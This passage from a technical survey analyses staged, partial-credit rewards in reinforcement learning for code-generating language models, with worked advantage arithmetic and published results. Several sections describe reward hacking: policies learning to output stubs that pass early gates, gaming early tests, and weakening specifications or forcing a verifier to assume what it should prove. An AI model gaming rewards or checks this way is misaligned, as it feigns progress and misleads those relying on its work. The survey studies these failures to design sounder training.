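Sijwali and Saha's scale gives a wrong program up to 0.6 of the full score, and Kadam's gives it 0.7. A designer can instead make each stage add more to the score than the one before. *RefineRL* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for competitive programming by treating each test in the last stage as a stage of its own. A program that passes k of T tests before its first failure scores (k/T)².

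Under this formula, test number k is worth (2k − 1)/T². With ten tests, the first is worth 0.01 and the last 0.19. A stub that passes only the first two tests earns 0.04, compared with 0.2 under a linear score. By the break-even rule, an attempt then needs about 4 successes, rather than 25, for every 100 failures on the first test to break even. The order of the tests now matters too. If the hardest test comes first, nearly every program scores 0 and the reward becomes almost binary.

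Fu and colleagues compared three rewards on a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, using the same training data for each. The table gives the percentage of problems each trained model solved in one attempt on two sets from LiveCodeBench.

| Reward | Version 5 (167 problems) | Version 6 (175 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 62.65 | 55.21 |
| Binary | 64.22 | 55.36 |
| Linear, k/T | 68.23 | 59.86 |
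| Squared, (k/T)² | 70.40 | 61.57 |

Fu and colleagues attribute the advantage of squaring to less "hacking" of early tests, but their comparison doesn't measure hacking. The gain from linear to squared is also small, at three or four problems on each set. The gain from binary to linear is about twice as large, whereas Li and colleagues found no reliable gain from pass-rate rewards. One possible reason is that Fu and colleagues stop counting at the first failure, so a program can't get credit for easy tests that come after a hard one it fails. They didn't test an ordinary pass rate, which would have shown whether this matters.

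### Scores that change during training

The best size for a credit depends on how often the policy succeeds, which changes as it learns. Wang and colleagues adjust for this in their schedule, which emphasizes syntax, then execution, then structural similarity over three periods. The reward includes the pass rate and the emphasized check at full weight, and the other two checks at a smaller weight. That smaller weight is the current batch's average score for syntax in the first period, for execution in the second, and for tests passed in the third.

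The same break-even calculation works for their weighted-sum reward, though it leaves out structural similarity, which would usually favor an honest attempt over a stub. In the first period, honest attempts break even with a stub at about 90 successes per 100 crashes if the average syntax score is 0.9. In the second, they need 100. In the third, the required success rate equals the average pass rate, so it is 5 successes per 100 crashes if the policy passes 5 percent of tests and 50 if it passes half. Credit for running therefore stays small in the third period while success is rare. The first two periods don't limit the credit this way, and they come when the policy is weakest.

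Wang and colleagues compared several versions on Qwen3-8B, running each three times and averaging over six benchmarks. The model solved 49.1 percent of problems when all the checks were added together from the start, 49.6 percent when the reward switched at fixed times, and 50.3 percent with the full method, which switched when progress stopped. Repeated runs typically differed by 0.2 or 0.3 points. Using only the pass rate gave 48.4 percent, about two points below the full method. The effect on speed was larger. The full method needed 49 percent of the training steps that a binary reward took to reach the same validation score, while adding all the checks from the start needed 70 percent.

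Their breakdown of errors shows which pass rates the reward improved. Compared with training on a binary reward, syntax errors, crashes and timeouts together fell by 6.5 percentage points, while correct programs rose by 2.4 points and wrong answers by 4.1. In net terms, nearly two-thirds of the programs that no longer failed early still gave a wrong answer. The expected-reward formula allows for this because it gives separate credit for passing each early gate, whether or not the program goes on to succeed.

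A different schedule begins with a binary reward and adds partial credit later. Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *Scheduled Partial-Credit RL for Reliable Code Generation with Small Language Models (WIP)*, tested it on 100 prompts with the small model from their pilot. The model trained on this schedule wrote valid Python for 63 percent of the prompts and passed at least one test for 9 percent. The model trained with partial credit from the start wrote valid Python for only 27 percent, and the one trained with only a binary reward scored below the fine-tuned model it started from.

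This order is surprising, because the usual argument for partial credit is that it helps a policy before it can succeed. The 27 percent figure is also odd. Valid syntax earns credit directly, and even a stub always has it, so a policy optimizing this reward well should have done much better. The weak result may therefore be due more to unstable training than to the scores. The scheduled version also had two phases of training, and the extra training could explain part of its lead.

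### Penalties and credits

Under group-relative training, it makes little difference whether the scores are shrinking penalties, like CodeRL's, or growing credits, like Sijwali and Saha's. Adding a constant to every score raises the group's average by the same amount, so the constant cancels when the method subtracts the average. Multiplying every score by a positive number also multiplies the standard deviation by that number, so it cancels when the method divides by the standard deviation. For example, adding 1 to CodeRL's scores and then halving them gives 0, 0.2, 0.35 and 1, which produce the same updates as the original scores. Without that division, doubling the scores doubles the update.

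This also limits how much a designer can achieve by making a credit small. In a group of seven crashes and one stub, the stub's advantage is about 2.5 whether its credit is 0.2 or 0.01, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the size of the credit. The relative size of the steps matters only in groups with at least three different scores. A credit that satisfies the break-even rule on average can still push the policy toward stubs on problems where no sample succeeds.

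The sign does matter when episodes can last several turns and vary in length. Suppose a model may submit up to five programs, each wrong one earns 0.2, and a correct one earns 1 and ends the episode. Solving the problem on the first turn earns 1.0, but so does submitting five wrong programs, and solving it on the fifth turn earns 1.8. Subtracting 0.2 from every score removes the reward for delay, because the subtraction applies on each turn and longer episodes therefore lose more.

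Penalties can cause the opposite problem. If the model loses 0.2 points for each wrong program and can stop at any time for a score of 0, another attempt is worth making only if its chance of success is above one in six. On problems hard enough that the chance is lower, the model's best strategy is to give up immediately.

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that repeated bonuses can favor long episodes in this way. A bonus given only once per milestone avoids the accumulation, but it can still change which of two episodes scores higher, as a single credit does for the stub.

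### Potential-based shaping

There is a way to add intermediate rewards without this side effect. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied tasks in which a learner moves through a series of states. A *potential* Φ gives each state a number, which can be a rough estimate of how close that state is to the goal. For each move from a state x to the next state x′, training adds the reward:

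F = γΦ(x′) − Φ(x)

Here γ is the discount, a number no greater than 1 that reduces the value of later rewards. With γ = 1, the learner gains points when the potential rises and loses the same number when it falls back.

Over a whole episode, these extra rewards add up to the final potential minus the initial one, because the first move adds Φ(x₁) − Φ(x₀), the second adds Φ(x₂) − Φ(x₁), and so on, and the intermediate terms cancel. If the final potential is always zero, the total is −Φ(x₀). The learner doesn't choose its starting state, so every policy's expected reward changes by the same amount and the best policy stays the same. The same cancellation works when γ is below 1, as long as the potential and the ordinary reward use the same discount.

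*HarnessMDP* (2026) proves this for language-model agents that take a fixed number of steps. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) states both conditions, the matching discount and the zero final potential. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that even a bad potential keeps all policies in the same order, though a bad one presumably does little to speed up learning.

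Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy optimal in some task, unless the designer knows more about the task. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides, retells one known failure, which involved a simulated bicycle. The learner was rewarded for moving toward a goal but not penalized for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles. With a potential-based reward, the penalty for moving away on one half of each circle would have cancelled the reward for moving closer on the other.

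A stage credit given once, at the end of a single output, doesn't meet the conditions for potential-based shaping. The episode has one step, from the prompt to the finished program. To write the credit as a difference in potential, the designer would have to give the finished program a potential of 0.2 or 0.4, but the final potential must be zero. With a final potential of zero, the shaping term is −Φ(prompt), which is the same for every sample from that prompt and cancels when training subtracts the group's average.

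*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) claims the guarantee for a bonus of this kind. It defines the potential of a partial answer as a score for the quality of its reasoning and sets the potential of the question to zero. It then adds up the changes in potential, which gives the score of the complete answer. The standard proof doesn't apply, because it requires the final potential to be zero and here it equals the bonus.

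A staged reward for a single output still gives a correct program the highest score, so a policy that solves every problem remains optimal. But the staged reward changes the ranking of imperfect policies, and every policy is imperfect during training. In the earlier example, the honest attempt scores higher than the stub under a binary reward (0.05 to 0), but lower under the staged reward (0.16 to 0.20). Potential-based shaping would preserve the binary reward's ranking of imperfect policies as well as the optimal policy.

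### A version for several turns

Stage credits can meet the conditions when the model has several turns. Suppose a model has three turns to write a program and sees the error messages after each. The potential is 0 before the first program or if the latest program doesn't compile, 0.2 if it compiles but crashes, and 0.4 if it runs but gives a wrong answer. The potential returns to 0 when the episode ends, whether the model succeeds or runs out of turns. The task reward is 1 for a correct program, and γ is 1.

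| Episode | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes, runs, then succeeds | +0.2 | +0.2 | 1 − 0.4 = +0.6 | 1 |
| Submits the same stub three times | +0.4 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Runs, then twice fails to compile | +0.4 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |

Each total equals the binary reward. The stub scores 0.4 at first, repeating it adds nothing, and the 0.4 is subtracted at the end. Without that subtraction, the stub would keep the 0.4, as it would under an ordinary staged reward.

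Some rewards for improvement resemble potentials but work differently. *COBALT* (2026) describes training for code generation over several turns, with a reward term equal to 0.1 × (the new program's pass rate − the best earlier pass rate). If the pass rate falls from 0.5 to 0.2 and then returns to 0.5, the model loses 0.03 for the fall and gains nothing for the recovery. A potential would return the 0.03. The term therefore discourages breaking a program that partly works, but it lacks the guarantee that comes with a potential. If training compares only samples that continue from the same earlier programs, the best earlier pass rate is the same for all of them and cancels, leaving a small reward for pass rate. For the main part of the reward, *COBALT* uses stages instead of the raw pass rate, because models trained on the raw rate in early tests learned to keep producing partly correct programs.

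The guarantee also limits how much a potential can help. A method that gives each episode one score and compares totals gets 1, 0 and 0 in the table, exactly as it would without the potential. If all the episodes fail, it still has nothing to learn from. A potential can help only when the method scores turns separately and gives extra weight to what happens soon after each turn. If the method instead adds up all later rewards and compares attempts from the same state, the potential cancels there as well.

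*PGPO* (2026) estimates the potential of a state from the results of the group's episodes, then uses the change in potential from one state to the next to calculate each turn's advantage, so different turns in one episode get different amounts of credit. But the original guarantee covers rewards from a fixed potential, while these estimates change with the policy and enter the advantage directly. According to *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, the guarantee can still hold when potentials change over time, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* notes that this result requires a specific structure and doesn't cover arbitrary changing bonuses. Despite its proof, *HarnessMDP* sets every potential to zero in its experiments and rewards only the final result.

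## How stage scores become updates

The arithmetic that turns scores into advantages is short, but it can give a credit of 0.1 the same force as a full success.

### Two ways to calculate an advantage

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), for years the standard method, trains a second network to predict how a half-written output will eventually score. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, points out that this is hard for programs and proofs, because the only score arrives after the last token. *Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO) does without the second network and compares samples for the same prompt with one another:

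1. The policy writes G samples for one prompt, often 8 or 16, and the cascade gives each a score r.
2. The software calculates the group's average score μ and its standard deviation σ.
3. Each sample's advantage is A = (r − μ) / σ.
4. Every token in the sample receives that advantage, and its probability moves up or down accordingly.

Clipping stops updates from pushing a token's probability further once it has changed by a set proportion, such as 20 percent, since the policy generated the sample.

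The original GRPO also averages over the tokens of each sample, so a 10-token stub has the same total weight as a 200-token honest attempt. If their advantages are equal, each token of the stub gets 20 times as much weight in the update. DAPO, a widely used variant, removes this difference by averaging over all the tokens in the group.

Leave-one-out training (RLOO) compares each sample with the average of the *other* samples, b, and uses r − b as the advantage. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that this differs from GRPO's subtraction, r − μ, only by a constant factor. The group's total score is r + (G − 1)b, so r − μ equals (r − b) × (G − 1)/G. With eight samples, the factor is 7/8, which a small change in the learning rate would cancel. The main difference is that GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, while RLOO and the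 GRPO variant Dr. GRPO do not.

### Why staging gives more groups a signal

Since equal scores produce no update, only a *mixed group*, one with at least two different scores, can teach the policy anything. If the outcomes that earn different scores have chances q₁, q₂, …, qₘ, then:

chance of a mixed group = 1 − (q₁^G + q₂^G + … + qₘ^G)

Suppose that 70 percent of a policy's programs fail to build, 25 percent build but do nothing else right, and 5 percent succeed fully. A binary reward gives the first two outcomes the same score, so the chance that a group of eight samples contains different scores is 1 − 0.95⁸ − 0.05⁸, or about 34 percent. A staged reward gives each outcome its own score, which raises the chance to 1 − 0.70⁸ − 0.25⁸ − 0.05⁸, or about 94 percent. The binary reward would need about 56 samples per prompt to reach the same chance.

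Using recorded success rates for 215,608 math problems, Bay and Yearick estimate that 44 percent of groups of eight answers would be uniform, either all correct or all wrong. Staging can make many of the all-wrong groups usable for training. *AUXSPEC* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) trains models to write formal specifications, and stage scores differed within 87.9 percent of the groups where its larger model had no full success.

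However, the model learns something narrower from the extra groups. In the example, 61 percent of all groups, and nearly two-thirds of the mixed groups, contain some programs that build and some that don't, but none that succeed. The model can only learn from these groups how to get a program to build.

The contrast is clearest under DAPO, which discards uniform groups and samples more prompts until the batch is full. Under the binary reward, DAPO would need about 48 prompts to collect 16 mixed groups, each with at least one success. Under the staged reward, it would need 17 prompts, but only about 6 of the 16 groups would contain a success.

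The extra signal also disappears once the policy learns to build every time. If the policy still succeeds only 5 percent of the time, both rewards produce mixed groups 34 percent of the time.

### Small credits at full size

Here those outcomes score 0, 0.1 and 1, the values Tan used for programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. The table shows the resulting advantages in three possible groups of eight.

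| Scores in the group | Method | Fails to build (0) | Only builds (0.1) | Succeeds (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six 0s, two 0.1s | GRPO | −0.58 | +1.73 | – |
| Six 0s, two 0.1s | RLOO | −0.03 | +0.09 | – |
| Six 0s, two 1s | GRPO | −0.58 | – | +1.73 |
| Six 0s, two 1s | RLOO | −0.29 | – | +0.86 |
| Five 0s, two 0.1s, one 1 | GRPO | −0.46 | −0.15 | +2.62 |
| Five 0s, two 0.1s, one 1 | RLOO | −0.17 | −0.06 | +0.97 |

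(Here σ is the standard deviation that divides by the number of samples. Some software divides by one less, which shrinks GRPO's advantages in a group of eight by about 6 percent.)

With six 0s and two 0.1s, the average is 0.025 and the standard deviation is about 0.043, so each program that builds gets an advantage of (0.1 − 0.025) / 0.043, or about 1.73. Two full successes among six failures would get the same advantage, because any reward with only two values acts like 0 and 1 after the division, as *Group Entropy-Controlled Policy Optimization* (2026) points out. RLOO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so under it the full successes would get ten times the advantage of the programs that only build.

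One success raises the average to 0.15 and lowers the advantage of programs that only build from +1.73 to −0.15. Subtracting the average causes this change of sign, so it also happens under RLOO. In a group of eight, a single success pushes every partly successful sample below the average if the partial credit is less than 1/7, or about 0.14. A credit of 0.4 can stay above the average until three of the eight samples succeed.

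How often training reinforces a program that builds but fails later checks therefore depends on the policy's success rate. At a 5 percent success rate, the chance that all seven other samples fail is 0.95⁷, or about 70 percent; at 20 percent, it is about 21 percent. Partial credit affects updates most on prompts where no sample succeeds, which are also the prompts where a stub earns more than a genuine attempt.

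A designer who wants a small credit to have a small effect can drop the division or change the divisor. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a study of recommender systems, compares the group's standard deviation with the whole batch's as the divisor. Batch scaling divides every group by the same number, so a group of 0s and 0.1s would get a tenth of the push that the same mixture of 0s and 1s gets. With group scaling and only two samples per group, the division keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards, according to *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026).

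The evidence on whether to divide is mixed. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing the division helped when scores were finely graded and noisy, and made little difference when they were sparse and noise-free. With a staged reward, the main worry is that the division magnifies a real difference that the designer meant to be small. Noise is less of a concern because compilers give fairly consistent results.

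Dropping the division by the standard deviation, σ, weakens updates on hard prompts. For right-or-wrong scores, Bay and Yearick prove that GRPO's update equals σ times the difference between the average gradients of correct and incorrect samples. Without the division, it is σ² times that difference. For the same difference, a group with one success in eight gets an update 66 percent as large as an evenly split group's under GRPO, but only 44 percent as large without the division. In their simulated training run, GRPO improved on the hardest prompts while Dr. GRPO stalled. The smaller updates may also explain why staging gave a weaker early gain under RLOO in an experiment described in the next section.

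### Credit inside the output

Every token in a sample shares one advantage, so a crash caused by one misspelled variable can make the correct lines less likely along with the faulty one.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *RLTF*, made an early attempt to use Python's error messages to focus the update on the faulty part of a program. They kept CodeRL's scores for the whole program and added a penalty of −0.3 only to the line named in the message. For errors with no single location, such as a timeout, the penalty covered the whole program. They added no penalty for a few errors, such as bad indentation, because the cause was too hard to locate. They also scaled the penalty by the program's length divided by the line's length. In a program of 200 tokens with a faulty line of 10, each token in that line got 20 times the weight.

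On APPS, adding the line penalty raised a 770-million-parameter model's pass@1 from 1.37 to 1.41 percent. The gain was larger with many attempts, from 18.31 to 19.32 percent at pass@1000. One weakness is that an error message gives the line where the program stopped, which may not be the line with the mistake. For example, an incorrect count can cause a division by zero ten lines later.

*StepCoder* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) instead excluded code that the tests did not run from the update, because it could not have affected the score. Tests often skip part of a program, such as a branch for unusual inputs. In one of the paper's examples, a test input ran only 75 percent of a correct solution. The full system reached a pass@1 of 36.1 percent on a cleaned-up version of APPS, against 35.5 percent without the exclusion. The system also started training with most of a correct solution already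 written and gradually left more for the model to complete. This mattered more than the exclusion, since pass@1 fell to 34.6 percent without it.

Neither approach helps much with stronger models, whose failed programs mostly run to the end and give a wrong answer. Such a program produces no error message, and if the tests run all of it, there is no unexecuted code to exclude. Kumar, Kumar and Gupta (2026), in *Execution-Grounded Credit Assignment for GRPO in Code Generation*, compare the failed program with a reference solution on the first test it fails. A second language model looks for the earliest point at which the two programs' variables differ, and the piece of code at that point receives the whole advantage.

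Kumar and colleagues trained the same model of 6.7 billion parameters with each method. It solved 78.6 percent of HumanEval before training, 77.9 percent with RLTF, 78.7 percent with StepCoder's exclusion, 79.0 percent with ordinary GRPO and 82.1 percent with their new method. The lead over GRPO is about five problems out of 164. The new method also adds hints from the reference solution to the training prompts, and the other methods do not. But when Kumar and colleagues aimed the update at random places, most of the gain disappeared, so the location seems to matter.

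Concentrating the update on faulty code is risky when failed programs can score above average. This method scores programs by pass rate, so one that passes eight of ten tests may well have a positive advantage. Under the published formula, all of that advantage goes to the faulty code, so training makes the mistake more likely. A staged reward would create many such cases, because some failures get a positive advantage whenever every program in a group fails but their scores differ. RLTF's line penalty avoids this problem because it is never positive.

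In the newest work, *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write browser games. A software agent plays each game, and when a click or key press works as it should, the browser records which functions ran. Tokens in those functions get a larger share of a positive advantage and a smaller share of a negative one.

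Wang and colleagues traced successes rather than failures because a failure may come from missing code, which has no tokens to adjust. The silent doubling program, for example, lacks only a print statement. They report that tracing successes made the games' functions improve faster during training.

### Ranking samples by the checks they pass

All these methods start with one score per sample, which can hide which checks the sample passed. *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a small task where this matters. A program must return "Fizz" for multiples of 3, "Buzz" for multiples of 11, "FizzBuzz" for multiples of both, and any other number unchanged. Each number from 1 to 60 is one test, and only 33 is a multiple of both.

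The policy here, which is not a language model, fills in three if-branches by choosing a divisor from 2 to 60 and one of the three words for each. That allows about 5.5 million programs, two of which are correct.

When Yamashita and colleagues used the pass rate as the reward for GRPO, the policy's programs passed 98.07 percent of the tests on average after 153,600 samples. Yet the chance that a program gave the right answer for 33 was only 0.03 percent.

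The structure of the task may explain this. A program that checks for multiples of 3 and then for multiples of 11 returns "Fizz" for 33, but it can get everything else right and score 59 out of 60. A correct program has to check for 33 first. A program that checks for 33 and then for 11, but has no branch for 3, fails on the other 19 multiples of 3 and scores at most 41. Because this pass rate is so much lower, training discourages the check for 33, which the policy still needs.

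Their remedy, POLPO (partial-order likelihood policy optimization), ranks one sample above another only if the first passes every test the second passes and at least one more. If each passes a test that the other fails, as with the programs that score 59 and 41, POLPO leaves the pair unranked.

To turn rankings into updates, POLPO gives each sample a value s = β log(π/π₀). Here π is the sample's probability under the current policy, π₀ is its probability under the starting policy, and β is a constant. If the group contains a single ranking, of sample A above sample B, the policy's probability for that ranking is:

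P(A above B) = e^s(A) / (e^s(A) + e^s(B))

Training changes the policy to raise this probability. When there are several rankings, training raises the probability that they all hold at once, which is the sum of the probabilities of every complete ordering of the group that fits them. Suppose one program passes tests 1 and 2, a second passes only test 1, and a third passes only test 3. The only ranking places the first program above the second. Three of the six possible orderings fit this ranking, and training doesn't favor any position for the third program.

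POLPO reached a 90 percent chance of writing a fully correct program in all five runs, after about 100,000 samples. Within 512,000 samples, GRPO did so in one of five runs when the reward was the pass rate and in none when the reward was binary. A version of POLPO that ranked programs by pass rate succeeded in three runs, so both the ranking rule and the new form of update seem to help.

The gains with language models were smaller. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, and on the introductory problems in APPS. The MBPP results are averaged over three runs, and the APPS results are from one run.

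| Method | MBPP, 0.6 billion parameters | MBPP, 4 billion parameters | APPS, 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.0 | 62.4 | 20.5 |
| GRPO, binary reward | 41.5 | 66.5 | 23.6 |
| GRPO, pass rate | 42.5 | 66.6 | 23.3 |
| POLPO | 44.7 | 67.9 | 25.9 |

Each MBPP problem has only three tests, so samples rarely pass conflicting sets of them. Ranking by pass rate would have given the same order in more than nine out of ten groups, so it is unclear how much of the MBPP gain comes from the ranking rule. POLPO also gets no training signal from a group in which no sample ranks above another. Groups where this happened even though the samples' results differed were rare, at about 1 percent or less.

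For a staged reward, POLPO's rule matters mainly within a gate that contains many tests. Between gates, it ranks outputs in the same order as the stages, because an output that gets further has passed everything passed by those that stopped earlier. Since the rule would use only that order, the designer would no longer have to choose the size of each credit. But a stub would still have an advantage, because a program that prints "0" passes every check that a crashing program passes, and at least one more.

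## Testing whether staged rewards help

A staged reward gives the policy more to learn from, but only experiments can show whether the trained model solves more problems. Experiments published in 2025 and 2026 produced conflicting results, and several compared the rewards under unequal conditions.

### What a fair comparison needs

The average reward during training can't show whether a staged or binary reward is better, because the two use different scales. A policy that learned to print "0" would seem to improve under a staged reward by passing the early gates, but not under a binary one. A fair comparison measures how often each run's outputs pass every gate on problems that neither run trained on.

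That measure should include both pass@1 and pass@k. Suppose one policy solves 40 of 100 problems every time and never solves the rest, while another solves 80 of them half the time. Both have a pass@1 of 40 percent. But with 16 samples per problem, the first still solves 40 and the second almost certainly solves all 80. A reward that narrows the policy to a few safe approaches can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@16.

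The runs also need equal compute. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, tested a dense reward for math problems. It scores a partial solution by having the model finish it several times and counting how often the answer is right. After equal numbers of updates, the dense reward was 1.5 percentage points ahead of an ordinary right-or-wrong reward. But the extra continuations took up 91 percent of the tokens the model generated. For the same number of generated tokens, the right-or-wrong reward allowed 584 updates instead of 50 and finished 14.3 points ahead, and with equal training time it was 7.8 points ahead.

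A staged reward needs no extra text, so that result doesn't directly apply to it, but smaller differences in computation remain. Under a binary reward, the software can stop at the first failed test, while a pass-rate reward requires it to run them all. Systems that discard uniform groups, however, generate more text per update under a binary reward, nearly three times as much in the earlier DAPO example.

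Researchers should compare methods both early in training, to see which learns faster, and late, to see whether the lead lasts. Singh and colleagues also tested a method that favors training prompts the model is expected to solve about half the time. It led by 1.9 points at the planned end of training, but by only 0.5 when both runs continued for twice as long. Researchers should choose both checkpoints in advance, since picking the best one afterward favors results that were high by chance.

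Results for the same prompt-selection method show how easily a single pair of runs can mislead. On a model with 0.6 billion parameters, the method helped by an average of 1.7 points over 54 random seeds but came out ahead in only 42. The published confidence interval implies that the difference between one pair of runs has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. At that noise level, an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of two points requires about eight pairs of runs, and a difference of one point requires about 24.

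Finally, researchers should tune the baseline as carefully as the new method. When Singh and colleagues doubled their baseline's learning rate on that small model, the baseline gained 1.9 points and caught up with prompt selection.

No published test of staged or pass-rate rewards for code meets all these conditions, so small differences between them deserve little weight.

### Partial credit for proof obligations

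The largest gains are in generating provably correct code. A program verifier tries to prove that a program meets its specification for every possible input. It splits the proof into *proof obligations*, such as showing that an array index stays in range or that the result has the required property. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) turned the verifier's list of failures into a reward.

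They trained models on two tasks. In annotation repair, the model receives a correct program and has to write its missing proof annotations, which are hints that a verifier needs to complete a proof. In code generation, it receives only the specification and has to write both the program and the annotations. The model has up to 20 turns, sees the verifier's error messages, and keeps the score of its best submission.

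A program earns between 0 and 1 for the share of obligations it proves, weighted by kind. Suppose a code generation task has two promises about the result and four safety checks. The promises as a group have a weight of 1, and the safety checks as a group have a weight of 0.5. A program that proves one promise and all four safety checks earns (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) / 1.5, or about 0.67. A complete proof adds a bonus of 2. A program that doesn't compile earns 0.

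Ma and colleagues count the obligations before the model starts, so it can't raise the share it proves by adding trivial ones. A model could still cheat by weakening the specification or by making the verifier assume what the model should prove. It loses 1 point for the first and 3 for the second, and either one forfeits the bonus. A model that never submits anything loses 1.5 points, because otherwise the policy might learn not to submit.

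In this report's terms, this is closer to a pass-rate reward than to a pure staged reward. It has a compile gate, then a score for the fraction of obligations proved, then a large final step.

The table shows the percentage of held-out programs that a 35-billion-parameter model fully verified. DafnyBench is mostly small textbook-style programs. SWE-Proof uses longer specifications based on changes to real Python projects.

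| Task | Before training | Binary reward | Credit for obligations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Proof, annotation repair | 3.1 | Not reported | 68.8 |
| SWE-Proof, code generation | 56.3 | Not reported | 100.0 |
| DafnyBench, annotation repair | 67.4 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
| DafnyBench, code generation | 66.1 | 71.0 | 93.5 |

The rise from 3.1 to 68.8 percent is the most striking result, but without a binary control it doesn't show that partial credit was necessary. With a binary reward, the model would probably still have had some successes to learn from. If it had a 3.1 percent chance of solving each problem on each attempt, about 22 percent of groups of eight attempts would contain a success. With 16 to 32 problems per update, roughly four to seven groups would contain one. The true number was probably lower, since successes tend to cluster on the easier problems. The percentages would also fit a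 test set of only 32 programs, with one solved before training and 22 after.

The DafnyBench runs include a control with a binary reward and the same environment, settings and number of training steps. Partial credit scored only 1.5 points higher than the control on annotation repair, a difference that could easily be chance, but 22.5 points higher on code generation.

The code generation runs included a helper, a frozen model already trained on annotation repair. It rewrote the annotations in each submission, and the better of the two versions counted. In the binary run, the helper had also trained on a binary reward, so the runs differed in both the model's reward and the helper's. But the helper can't explain the gap, because with partial credit and no helper, the model still verified 88.7 percent, well above the 71.0 percent that the binary run reached with one.

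Ma and colleagues attribute the gap to groups in which every attempt fails, because the model learns nothing from them under a binary reward. But the model starts with an average success rate of 66.1 percent. If it had that chance on every problem, fewer than one in 5,000 groups of eight attempts would fail completely. The explanation works only if the average includes many problems that the model almost never solves.

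The size of the gap is still somewhat uncertain. Ma and colleagues chose each run's best checkpoint by its score on the held-out programs, then reported that same score. They tested only one attempt per program, so they report no pass@k. They also don't report how much results varied across repeated runs, so the binary-reward run, which gained only five points, may have done badly by chance. Even so, 22.5 points is far more than the chance differences Singh and colleagues measured.

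### Other results in favor

The closest test of rewarding ordered stages comes from robot control. *Temporal GRPO* (2026) compares a reward for completed stages with a single score for the whole attempt on LIBERO-Long, a set of long manipulation tasks. With equal training budgets and three seeds each, the stage reward reached a success rate of 94.7 percent (standard deviation 0.9 points), and the single score reached 88.4 percent (1.5 points). Comparing robots only with others in the same stage raised the rate further, to 99.1 percent. Unlike a program that merely compiles, a robot that has moved an object to the right place has usually finished part of the job for good.

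For code, *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) reports that dense rewards based on tests beat sparse ones with each of several sets of training tests. Denser rewards also did better in two studies of agents, which work through a task over many steps. In *Tev* (2026), rewarding progress raised the success rate of a 9-billion-parameter model by four percentage points over rewarding only the final result. *FLARE* (2026) compares rewards for coding agents using the same starting model, data, and number of attempts. The dense reward did better on all four benchmarks, but it came from a learned model that grades each step, so the result is weak evidence about rewards from compilers and tests.

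Several experiments from earlier sections had results in the same direction, though most changed other things besides the partial credit. SecureCodeRL's pilot doesn't help answer this question because it had no control run with a binary reward.

### Pass rates against binary rewards

The most detailed negative result comes from Li and colleagues, who published a comparison of pass-rate and binary rewards on three models in May 2026. They trained all three models with GRPO and one also with RLOO.

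The training set contained 3,521 programming problems from LiveCodeBench and LeetCode. Each run lasted 768 updates, with 64 problems per update and 16 samples per problem, or about 786,000 programs. The current policy generated the samples for each update, and only the reward differed between runs. The table shows the average results, in percent, on 403 newer problems.

| Model and method | Reward | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@8 | pass@16 |
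|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | Binary | 40.6 | 50.6 | 54.3 | 57.6 |
| | Pass rate | 40.9 | 50.0 | 53.1 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | Binary | 41.0 | 50.7 | 54.8 | 58.8 |
| | Pass rate | 40.8 | 50.3 | 54.0 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | Binary | 46.4 | 53.9 | 56.6 | 59.1 |
| | Pass rate | 44.2 | 52.4 | 54.9 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | Binary | 22.9 | 26.9 | 28.8 | 30.5 |
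| | Pass rate | 22.8 | 26.6 | 27.8 | 28.8 |

At pass@1, three of the four differences are 0.3 points or less. At pass@16, the pass-rate reward scores lower in every comparison, by 1.7 to 2.3 points. Li and colleagues report no repeated runs, so any one of these gaps could be due to chance. The consistent direction at pass@16 is more suggestive of a real difference, and it would fit a policy that converges on fewer approaches.

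In the main GRPO run, the pass-rate reward was clearly ahead of the binary reward at first, but the binary reward caught up later. The early lead was much smaller under RLOO, perhaps because, as Li and colleagues suggest, RLOO doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

The first model learned to solve almost the same problems with either reward. Li and colleagues counted a training problem as solved if any of the model's samples passed every test. The two GRPO runs had the same result on 97 percent of these problems, with both solving 2,650 and neither solving 774. They had the same result on 94 percent of the test problems. The binary run solved 15 test problems that the pass-rate run missed and missed 8 that the pass-rate run solved, a split that chance would often produce.

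Two variations made little difference. Giving more weight to harder tests led to a pass@1 of 40.4 percent and a pass@16 of 55.3 percent. Switching from a pass-rate reward to a binary one after 256 updates led to 40.6 and 57.8 percent, almost exactly the same as using a binary reward throughout, so the early lead brought no lasting benefit.

Li and colleagues then looked for the reason. The pass-rate reward wasn't too coarse, since 77.5 percent of the groups with any difference in score contained at least three different scores. They therefore tested whether the updates moved the model toward correct programs.

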